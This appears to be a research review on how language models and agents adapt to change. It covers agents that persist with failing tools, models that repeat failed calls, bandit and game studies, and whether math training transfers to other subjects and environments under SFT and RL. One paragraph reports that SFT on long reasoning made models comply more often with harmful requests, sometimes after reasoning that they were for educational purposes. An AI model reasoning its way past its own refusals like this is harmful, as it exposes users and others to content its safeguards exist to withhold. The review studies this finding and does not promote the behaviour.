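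Group A worked for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then continued each session in three ways: B kept working, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. After 25 more requests, each session branched again in the same way.

After a change, every call to the old tools failed and every call to the working group of tools succeeded, so an old tool was always a worse way to find a time. The agent had no warning of this, but it could see all the tools and find out which ones worked by trying them.

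An agent that calls both an old tool and a working one still completes the task, so Ye recorded the off-target rate, the share of requests on which the agent called no tool from the working group. The table shows this rate for the 25 requests after the first branching, based on 16 runs per model. The last column shows how many tasks the agent completed when C was the working group.

| Model | Off-target, B keeps working | Off-target, A works again | Off-target, C works for the first time | Tasks completed with C |
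|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2% | 0% | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 0% | 0% | 39% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 19% | 17% | 57% | 39% |

In the control column, where B keeps working, Gemini still missed the working group on 19% of requests. The change to C therefore accounts for only 38 percentage points of its 57% miss rate when C was the working group. In a smaller test with six runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 missed C on 1% of requests.

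Off-target calls are perseveration only if the agent had already adopted the old method. Ye counted an agent as having settled on B if it used B for at least 80% of its calls for finding a time during the last five requests before the change. DeepSeek settled on B in 12 of its 16 runs. In those runs, it missed C on 36% of requests and went back to B each time it missed. Gemini settled on B in 10 runs, where it missed C on 71% of requests and went back to B in 93% of those cases. MiMo settled on B in only two runs, so most of its failures came from never having found a stable method.

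GPT-5.5 had also settled on B in only two runs, but for a different reason. It usually called several groups at once. When C was the working group, it called all three on 51% of requests. This wasted calls but usually succeeded.

Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, penalises agents that hedge by splitting their calls between groups. It is the product of the working group's share of calls after each change. An agent that divides its calls equally between a working group and a useless one after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it completes every task. A low score, such as GPT-5.5's average of 0.14, therefore does not show that an agent clings to a failed method.

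Two of the models improved greatly when the prompt included a rule to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and not mix groups. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, and neither missed C again. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 0.25 to 0.32 and MiMo's from 0.13 to 0.15, while MiMo's off-target rate with C rose from 34% to 44%. Since the rule is almost a complete description of the best strategy for this test, the gains show that two of the models could follow the strategy, but it remains unclear whether they would work it out for themselves.

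A clearer error message did not have the same effect. When failed tools returned a message saying they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's accuracy on one sequence of changes was 0.05, compared with 0.06 with the original message, and DeepSeek's also barely changed. These comparisons used only four or five runs with the new message.

The number of tools agents call also depends on how the descriptions relate the tools to one another. In two other domains, Ye described the same groups of tools either as parts of one service or as competing providers. Agents called fewer groups per request when the groups were described as competitors, in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. With five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five when they were described as one service and about one when they were described as competitors. Some of its hedging may therefore be a reasonable response to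 descriptions that do not say whether one tool is enough. Gemini also narrowed its choice, but to a group that did not work.

Ye suggests that more capable models tend to hedge and less capable ones to persist, but the evidence comes from very few models. DeepSeek kept its tendency in a second harness, where it missed the working group on more than 70% of requests after each time that group changed, though there were only four runs. No people took the test, so its rates cannot be compared directly with those from the water jar experiments.

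### Repeating a call that has just failed

Harnesses usually keep a failed call and its error message in the context, assuming the model will learn from them. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this assumption with six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main tests used a simulated office with 12 tools. Gumaan took correct calls, introduced errors such as a missing or renamed argument, and measured how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after seeing it fail.

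In all six models, seeing the failure made the same call more likely. Its log-probability rose by an average of 17.38, or about 1.03 per token, which multiplies the probability of each token by about 2.8. Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token, the models repeated the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Nearly all of these repeats came from three models in the SmolLM2 family, which repeated the call on 43%, 41% and 27% of items. The other three did so on 3%, 0% and 0%. The 0% rate before the failure is unsurprising, since the experimenter wrote the faulty calls.

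Repeating such a call was always worse than making the correct one, because the simulated office would reject it every time. Outside the experiment, a retry can make sense if the failure is temporary, such as a lost connection.

The failure record could have this effect in two ways. The model might copy text that is now in its context, or it might misread the error message. To separate them, Gumaan added a condition in which the harness recorded the call but replied only with a neutral acknowledgement. Let C be the original context and a the call. The effects are:

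copying = log P(a | C, a, neutral reply) − log P(a | C)

message = log P(a | C, a, error message) − log P(a | C, a, neutral reply)

The total change is the sum of the contributions from copying and the error message. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, copying contributed 9.91 and the error message 4.00, for a total of 13.91. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the increase.

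In the office tasks, the error message made the call slightly more likely instead of less likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second set of tests, on repairing short programs, error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, so the models evidently got some information from them. But the tendency to copy the text outweighed this effect by about 61 to 1.

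Across all six models, replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase in the probability of repeating it. In two of the models, a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well as the description, but neither a more detailed error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls had a clear effect.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions in 24 tasks, with up to six steps for each.

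| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Keeps both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
| Keeps both, but blocks the exact text of failed calls | 42% | 8% |
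| Replaces the call and blocks its text | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failed attempt caused by far the most repetition. This returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake, and greedy decoding gives the same output for the same context. Random sampling would allow some variation.

Less repetition did not mean more success. After the harness blocked one faulty call, the model wrote it again with parts of the error message as an extra argument. The instruction raised the success rate, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With 24 tasks, the difference between 42% and 58% is four tasks.

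It is unclear whether larger models have the same problem. Within the SmolLM2 family, the increase per token fell from 1.21 in the smallest model to 0.71 in the largest. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. Ye's results show that much more capable models can keep calling tools that fail, but they don't show why. DeepSeek's context contained many earlier successes with the old tools as well as the failures, and Ye did not measure the effect of either.

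The two experiments also had different results on whether instructions help. Ye gave agents a rule for what to do after a failure, while Gumaan told them what not to do. That may explain part of the difference, but the models that benefited from Ye's rule were also far more capable. Giving both instructions to the same models would help separate the two explanations.

### Choices that follow the last payoff

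Language models do not always persist with an old choice, and those in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) had nearly the opposite tendency. Horowitz and Plonsky compared 110 people with two inexpensive models that are now old, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each player chose between two options 100 times without knowing the odds, and after every choice saw what both options had paid. Each model saw its history either as an ordinary conversation or as a full summary before each choice.

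Only one of the four tasks had a weakly dominated option. In that task, one option paid 6 and the other paid 8 on the same random half of the rounds, and both paid 0 on the rest. People chose the better option in 91% of rounds. Gemini chose it in 96% of rounds with the summary and 67% without it, and GPT-4o mini chose it in 77% with the summary and 59% without it.

In the other three tasks, the worse option was worse only on average. In one, a player chose between a certain 0 and a risky option that paid 1 nine times out of ten and lost 10 otherwise, for an average of −0.1. People chose the risky option in 71% of rounds, and the models chose it in 74% to 90%.

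The models mostly chose whichever option had paid more in the previous round. This rule matched 78% to 91% of their choices across the four tasks, compared with 67% of people's. In the risky task, the models avoided the option immediately after a loss of 10 but largely returned to it one round later. Even with access to the whole history, they did not consistently choose the option with the better average.

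Such a player would abandon a failed method quickly, though it would also abandon a good one after a single bad result. Unlike in Ye's test, these players saw the reward the other option would have given. An agent calling a broken tool learns nothing about the tools it doesn't call, like the value learner that never explores. The odds also stayed the same for all 100 rounds, so the experiment does not show how the models would respond to a lasting change.

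### An opponent who changes strategy

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, changed the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Whether the player's old strategy is now worse than an alternative depends on the new opponent. Cooperating with an opponent who always defects earns 0 per round, while defecting earns 1, but cooperation may still be the better choice against an opponent who responds to the player's moves.

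The paper is inconsistent about how people and models compare. According to the abstract, models match or surpass human adaptability, but according to the introduction, they adapt more slowly than people. The results table supports the abstract, since the best model took 3.7 rounds to recover after the change and people took 5.4. People are also described in the text as cooperating more than the model after the change, but the rates in the table are 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model.

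The payoffs in the table are also hard to believe. A player earns at most 3 points in a round by cooperating and at most 5 by defecting, so a player who cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 3.37. The table gives 4.25 for the model that cooperated at that rate against an unchanging opponent.

Only ten people took part, and Singh and colleagues state in the paper's checklist that the study had no human subjects. The measure of adaptation is also doubtful. If recovery means returning to the earlier rate of cooperation, as the discussion of the results suggests, a player that goes back to cooperating with an opponent that always defects would count as having adapted. The study therefore provides no reliable evidence that people adapt faster than models, or the reverse.

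### Knowing the better action without taking it

Agents sometimes persist with a method even after noting that it has failed. In one of Ye's runs, DeepSeek had used group A from the start and never moved to B. When C became the working group, DeepSeek tried two tools from A, wrote "All failed", and then took a time from a tool meant for comparing time zones. It did much the same for the next 24 requests. In another run, MiMo noted one failure after another but kept trying tools from A and B, then drafted an email saying that no time was available. Both models noted that particular tools had failed, but neither wrote that C might work, so it is unclear whether they had identified the better action.

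Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied models that state the better action but fail to take it, which they call the knowing-doing gap. They also studied greedy choice (distinct from greedy decoding), in which an agent keeps taking the action that has looked best so far without exploring the others. Their tests included bandit problems, in which each option gives a random reward around its own average. The worse option in these problems usually has a lower average reward but can still give more on some tries. They report that RL fine-tuning on the models' own written reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap. Ye proposes this general kind of training for the models that did not respond to the added rule, but has not tested it.

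## Language models trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects

Mathematics is a convenient subject for training a language model to reason because a program can check the final answer. Developers hope the model will then reason better about other subjects too, but two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether it does. One found that reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics also improved models' work in other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often damaged their general abilities. The other found that the gains from RL were inconsistent and could disappear in subjects that need a different kind of reasoning.

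### The same problems taught by SFT and by RL

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. This 14-billion-parameter model had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Two copies learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a larger model's solutions, filtered to those with correct final answers. The solutions for one copy included a long passage of thinking, and those for the other did not. The third copy learned through reinforcement learning (RL). It wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training made the correct ones more likely.

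The table shows scores, in percent, on nine of the 12 tests.

| Test | Before training | SFT with thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
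| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. They divide the change on each test by the score before training, then average these relative gains within each group of tests:

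index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

The index resembles Hongler and Emil's transfer value, except that it uses relative gains. On tests that need little reasoning, such as the last three in the table, it was 29.3 for RL and −41.2 for SFT with thinking. It was −250.2 for SFT without thinking, although that model had a higher average score on these tests than the other SFT model (29.0 against 21.1). Its index was so low because it had improved little at mathematics, which made the denominator small.

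On science, programming, healthcare and planning, the paper reports an index of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with thinking. Calculating the index from the published scores instead gives about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT. Both of these figures come mostly from ACPBench, where the model scored 10.7% before training. Without ACPBench, the index falls to 15 for RL and about 0 for SFT, so RL has a clear advantage, but much less of its improvement carries over than when ACPBench is included.

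Some of these scores are too low to reflect a lack of ability. ACPBench used multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would normally earn more than 10.7%. On HaluEval, the model must judge whether a text contains invented facts, so guessing should earn about 50%, but the SFT model got 2.3%. It probably failed to answer in a form that the scoring program could read. At least part of the apparent loss of general ability may be a problem with answer format.

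Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing mathematical reasoning models, most of them trained by other groups, and list indices for 15. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had negative indices and five of the six RL models had positive ones. But seven of the SFT models had started from versions already trained to follow instructions, so those seven had more general ability to lose than the RL models, which had all started from versions without that training. The experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base avoids this problem because every copy had the same starting point.

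### RL models compared with their starting points

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 RL models with the models they were trained from. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming and what the researchers call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which included medicine, law, finance and checking facts in tables. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and lowered it by 3.2 points in the others.

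These averages combine very different results. Eight of the 18 models did worse than their starting points even in the subjects they had trained on, so they provide no evidence about whether gains carry over. Of the ten that improved in their training subjects, four also improved in other subjects. With one training method, Absolute Zero Reasoner, the model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other subjects, while the one with 14 billion gained about 25 in programming and 24 in other subjects.

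Format may also have affected this study. A model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score about 33%, so neither result is a good measure of medical reasoning.

Existing models differ in their training data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one of the three subjects. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and programming, and the copy trained on programming improved at programming, but both got worse at the knowledge tasks.

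The third copy, trained on knowledge tasks, got worse at those tasks and better at mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills that mathematics needs. This explanation is hard to accept because the model got worse at the tasks it had practised. RL might instead have taught it something useful on any long problem, such as finishing its answer before reaching the length limit.

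They repeated the mathematics experiment with a second RL algorithm and with a different model:

| Starting model and RL algorithm | Change in mathematics | Change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DAPO | +4.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.5 | +1.4 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that none of these variations helps, because the gap between the two columns stays at about 5 points. But the Llama model's gain in other subjects was statistically significant, and it is positive transfer by the usual definition.

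### How far the two studies disagree

Huan and colleagues mainly claim that RL transfers better than SFT. Hu and colleagues did not train any models with SFT, so their results can't contradict this claim. RL could transfer better than SFT and still reduce performance in some subjects.

The studies also started from models at different stages. Hu and colleagues began RL with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned by SFT to imitate long solutions from a stronger model. Huan and colleagues list its 7-billion-parameter relative among their SFT models, so RL in Hu and colleagues' study began at about the point where SFT ended in theirs. Learning to reason at length and state a clear answer can by itself improve a model a lot in many subjects, so a model that already does this has less to gain.

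The results mostly agree where the two studies cover the same subjects. In both controlled experiments, RL on mathematics improved programming performance. Huan and colleagues did not test law or finance, and their closest match to Hu and colleagues' knowledge tasks was HeadQA, where RL added only 2.6 points.

The two studies also calculate their averages differently. Huan and colleagues average relative changes in score, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%. Hu and colleagues average changes in percentage points and give more weight to tests with more questions. A large relative gain on a test with few questions can dominate the first average and hardly affect the second.

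Results from a model with 14 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion still conflict on knowledge tasks. Running the law and finance tests on the three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base would largely resolve this conflict.

### Changing one rule of a familiar task

Testing a model on law after training it on mathematics changes the knowledge, wording and reasoning at once. Chu and colleagues (2025) changed much less between training and test in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tasks is a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gives the new values.

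Suppose the cards are a king, a six and two fours. Under the training rule a king counts as 10, and 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24. Under the test rule it counts as 13, so the same sum comes to 27, but 4 × (13 − 6) − 4 = 24. Both rules require the same arithmetic and answer format, so a model that solves such hands under the training rule and fails under the test rule evidently has both skills. It may have learned that a king is worth 10 instead of learning to look up its value in the prompt.

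The other task is to follow directions through city streets. The agent gives its turns as compass directions in training and as left or right in the test. This is closer to a pure change of format, since the streets and the destination stay the same, but the agent also has to keep track of which way it is facing when it uses left and right.

In both tasks, RL improved performance under the new rule and SFT reduced it. The training examples used only one rule, so a model could get them right either by reading the rule or by memorising its results, just as a CoinRun agent could succeed in training by heading for either the coin or the end of the level. RL used the same kind of examples and still transferred better. However, the RL models had already gone through some SFT, so the experiment compares more SFT with a switch to RL, and does not show what RL would do alone.

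### Longer training and better examples

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that such results reflect how researchers have used SFT more than SFT itself. Chu and colleagues' examples did not include long written reasoning, and Huan and colleagues made only one and a half passes through their training data. Ren and colleagues first repeated the short training, using the same Qwen3-14B-Base model and 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics, a little better at some other subjects and worse at following instructions.

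Training then continued for eight passes. Scores on many tests outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above the original model's. Answers became much longer early on, often because the model kept exploring unproductive ideas, and then shortened as the scores recovered. Several other models showed the same dip and recovery in scores.

Another comparison varied how often the model saw each example. All three schedules in the table used 640 updates. The model saw the same total number of examples under the first two schedules and eight times as many under the third.

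| Test | Before training | 20,000 examples, one pass | 2,500 examples, eight passes | 20,000 examples, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 48.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 46.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 68.9 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 72.8 |

Training repeatedly on a small set of examples worked better than training once on a large set, except on HaluEval. This is surprising if SFT mainly encourages memorisation, because repetition should increase it. But scores fell across most subjects when training combined 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

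The HaluEval scores also suggest that short training doesn't fully explain the earlier study's results. Huan and colleagues' SFT model scored 2.3% on that test, while the same base model scored 75.2% here after one pass of training. The two groups' scores for the base model already differed before training, at 35.7% and 54.7%, so differences in prompts or scoring probably account for much of the disagreement.

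Ren and colleagues' SFT, with eight passes through all 20,480 examples, raised programming scores by 17.6 points and science scores by 19.2. RL on the same starting model raised them by 10.9 and 15.1 in Huan and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different test set-ups and amounts of training, so the results don't show that SFT is better than RL, but they do show that gains from SFT on mathematics can carry over to other subjects. Ren and colleagues' results also don't show how RL would have done under their conditions. In an online discussion of *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, someone who appears to be one of its authors confirmed that they ran no experiments on RL models.

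The content of the examples also mattered. When Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on NuminaMath, a set of lower-quality mathematics solutions, its programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% and its mathematics did not improve. When they removed the thinking from their own examples and kept only the final explanations, the model scored 17.0% on AIME instead of 66.0%, although it followed instructions slightly better.

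The model also improved when trained only on long written solutions to Countdown, a game much like the card task, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its AIME score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Countdown involves little mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model probably learned habits such as checking a result and backtracking when an approach fails.

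These habits transferred better to some models than to others. InternLM2.5-20B, which began with much lower scores, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME after the Countdown training. Small Qwen models gained little from the long mathematics solutions, and some got worse even at mathematics. They tended to write longer answers without reasoning better, as if they had copied only the style.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found a similar dependence on initial ability, this time for RL. The researchers trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to calculate probabilities from diagrams of cause and effect. There were three kinds of questions: what one observation implies about another, what would follow from an intervention, and what would have happened in different circumstances. Models trained with RL did better than those trained with SFT on kinds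 of questions they hadn't been trained on, but only for certain combinations of model size and training questions. RL helped most when a model could already reason about such problems fairly well before training.

SFT on long reasoning also made models comply with harmful requests more often, an effect that does not show up in Ren and colleagues' subject tests. The models sometimes complied after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes. The effect was much smaller when the training examples left out the reasoning. A habit of looking for ways around obstacles may help a model solve mathematics problems and also help it find reasons not to refuse.

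### What changes inside the model

Huan and colleagues propose that RL preserves general abilities because it changes the model less than SFT does. They gave each model the same questions before and after training, reduced the activity in each layer to two numbers, and measured how far the average position moved. On mathematics questions, it moved 8.5 units under RL and 19.2 under SFT with thinking. On the tests that need little reasoning, however, it moved almost as far under RL (36.9 units) as under SFT (38.2), although the RL model's average score was 53.2% and the SFT model's was 21.1%. Distance also predicted damage poorly among the other models. Two 32-billion-parameter SFT models, S1.1 and LIMO, both moved 7.5 units on these tests, but their transferability indices were −36.8 and −6.7.

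Changes in the models' output fit the proposal better. On IFEval, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and original models' word probabilities was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT without thinking. Huan and colleagues also asked the models to write a resignation email. They counted the words or word pieces whose rank among the possible next words had changed, and found 14 for RL and 158 for SFT with thinking. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are more suited to solving a problem than to writing an email. The count exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a longer answer has more places where a word can change.

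RL may also have changed the model less because the learning rate for SFT was 50 times as high. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports further experiments and points to a different cause: whether the model learns from its own answers, which is called on-policy training. RL normally works this way, while SFT usually teaches a model to imitate text from a person or another model. According to this version, on-policy training transferred better whether the training signal came from RL or from supervised learning.

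This makes the choice between RL and SFT less important than the source of the training answers. But Ren and colleagues' examples all came from other models, and what their models learned through SFT still carried over after enough training. On-policy training may therefore avoid the early dip, but it may not be necessary for transfer. The commenter in the online discussion similarly guesses that the dip comes from the sudden change to an unfamiliar kind of text, which RL hardly involves.

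Imitating another model may also hide an ability without removing it. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on LessWrong, describes a fine-tuned model with two modes. In one mode, habits picked up from its training examples made it perform worse, while in the other it performed as well as before. If the SFT models in other studies are similar, changing the prompt might recover some of the ability they seem to have lost.

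In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to explain transfer by studying features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to have a recognisable role. They trained the same base model on the same data, once with RL and once with SFT. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training. They then studied questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model did not, and found a small set of features involved in many kinds of task.

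Disabling those features made the RL model worse on other tasks, and amplifying them made the base model better. The second result is more informative, because disabling features that all reasoning needs would harm any model, whether or not those features were involved in transfer. If amplifying a feature improves the base model, the model must already have had some useful ability that the feature supports. RL training may therefore transfer partly by making an existing ability easier to use. This also fits the earlier finding that a base model, given enough attempts, could solve problems that RL seemed to have taught it to solve.

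Reasoning models trained with RL can lose general abilities. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) addresses this by mixing general tasks back into the training and giving more weight to objectives on which the model is doing badly or erratically. The paper reports that this preserved general abilities in two models that work with images and text, and also improved their reasoning.

### From puzzles to mathematics

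Training on other tasks can also carry over to mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles whose solutions must satisfy a set of constraints. They tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct.

| Stage | Problems solved in 32 attempts |
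|---|---|
| Before the puzzles | 16% |
| After SFT on puzzles | about 23% |
| After ordinary RL on puzzles | about 29% |
| After RL with a novelty bonus | 36% |

SFT contributed about as much as ordinary RL, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only RL carries over. The two stages seem to have changed the model's reasoning in different ways. Maniparambil and colleagues sorted its written reasoning into nine kinds of step, such as computing, verifying, hypothesising and backtracking. SFT introduced a range of steps, and RL combined them into longer chains of computing and verifying. RL also made the model hypothesise and backtrack less, perhaps because it didn't need to do either to solve the training puzzles.

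To counter this, the researchers gave extra reward to correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before RL. Hypothesising and backtracking became more common again, and the share of problems the model solved was about 7 percentage points higher than after ordinary RL.

Allowing 32 attempts favours variety. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32. Trying many different approaches can therefore raise this score a lot while barely improving a typical answer. That gain is useful to someone who can check every answer, but a person who asks the model once may hardly notice it.

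## Language-model agents moved to other environments and tools

The models in the mathematics studies mostly answered one question at a time. An agent that shops on a website or works in a simulated house takes many steps, and each step depends on how the environment responded to the last one. Moving such an agent to a new environment usually changes the objective, the format, and the background knowledge it needs all at once.

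### Five environments tested in every combination

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent by RL in one of five text-based environments and tested it in all five. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, a game, it crafts items from Minecraft. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks such as heating food and putting it away, and in BabyAI, it finds and handles objects in a grid world. The available actions also differ, from only searches and clicks in WebShop to 13 commands in ALFWorld, including "open", "heat" and "slice".

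The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each environment. The table shows the 7B model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each test task.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SearchQA | TextCraft | WebShop | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 26.56 | 67.00 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 28.59 | |
| ALFWorld | 92.00 | 72.91 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 34.31 | +3.13 |
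| BabyAI | 28.13 | 88.79 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 10.25 | −3.23 |
| SearchQA | 16.75 | 80.33 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 47.07 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 31.50 | 77.95 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 38.30 | +6.65 |
| WebShop | 24.13 | 79.21 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 86.50 | +4.75 |

Held-in scores rose by 15 to 65 points. Of the 20 held-out scores, 15 improved, but the average gain across all 20 was only 3.4 points. The average held-out gain for the 3-billion-parameter model was almost the same, at 3.3 points.

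Much of the held-out improvement comes from BabyAI. Training in any of the other four environments raised the BabyAI score, by 10.6 points on average. Without BabyAI, the average held-out gain falls to about 1.7 points. In *Continual World*, some targets similarly benefited from almost any source. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easy targets because they need little background knowledge. ALFWorld and SearchQA are harder because they accept only exact actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for instance, answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens."

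The largest held-out gain was 18.5 points, from SearchQA to WebShop. In one example the researchers examined, the untrained model pasted the whole product description into the search box and then chose an item from the wrong category. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product. Both environments reward good searches, so the search skill seems to have carried over despite the change of format. Not all training produced this skill, since a model trained in ALFWorld kept sending nearly identical queries when tested on SearchQA.

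Transfer was much stronger when only the difficulty of the tasks changed. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones. Training the larger model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 after training on the hard tasks. In ALFWorld, the score on hard tasks rose from 21.4 to 89.7 after training on easy tasks and to 94.6 after training on hard ones. The agents could evidently apply what they had learned to harder tasks of the same kind, so memorisation of the training tasks alone does not explain the small gains elsewhere in the grid.

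The grid has no confidence intervals, and some of the test sets are small. BabyAI has 90 test tasks and TextCraft has 100, so a change of one or two points could easily be chance. *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, the ICML 2026 version of the paper, describes transfer to unseen environments as "unstable" in its abstract, where the earlier abstract had "weaker". "Unstable" fits the grid better, because individual results range from a gain of 18.5 points to a loss of 18.3.

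### The list of valid actions

That loss came from training in BabyAI, which cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI appears to be a harmful source only because of this result. The average change across the other four environments is −3.2 points, but it rises to +1.8 across the remaining three when WebShop is excluded.

BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that an agent trained there comes to depend on the list and loses some of its ability to reason over many steps, so it fails to produce valid actions where there is no list.

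The smaller model's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Neither WebShop nor ALFWorld supplies a list at every step, so an agent that depended on one should have trouble in both. The smaller model had the same list during training, but its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50. The larger model's ALFWorld score rose slightly, from 26.56 to 28.13. Perhaps only the larger model came to depend on the list, but then something else must explain the smaller model's lower ALFWorld score.

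Further training also shows that the larger model had not lost the skills it needed for WebShop. When Xi and colleagues trained the BabyAI model on SearchQA, its WebShop score rose from 10.25 to 33.71, above the original model's score, even though it had never trained on WebShop. Practice with searching may have taught it something new, or it may have restored habits that BabyAI had suppressed, such as writing its own query instead of choosing from a list. TextCraft and ALFWorld don't supply a list either, but training on them after BabyAI raised the WebShop score only to 17.95 and 13.60 respectively, so practice without a list was not enough for a full recovery.

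Two students tested the explanation directly in their final project for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford University. The project was not peer-reviewed. They trained two copies of the 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI under the same conditions, except that one had the list at every step and the other had only a few fixed examples of how to write an action.

| Test | Before training | Trained with the list | Trained without the list |
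|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, list shown | 27.3% | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| BabyAI, list hidden | 18.8% | 27.3% | 28.1% |
| ALFWorld | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| ALFWorld, list added | not reported | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The students concluded that the list does not cause the failure to transfer. Their second row is the best evidence. Hiding the list lowered the untrained model's score by 8.5 percentage points but lowered the score of the model trained with the list by only 4.8, so training had not made the model more dependent on the list.

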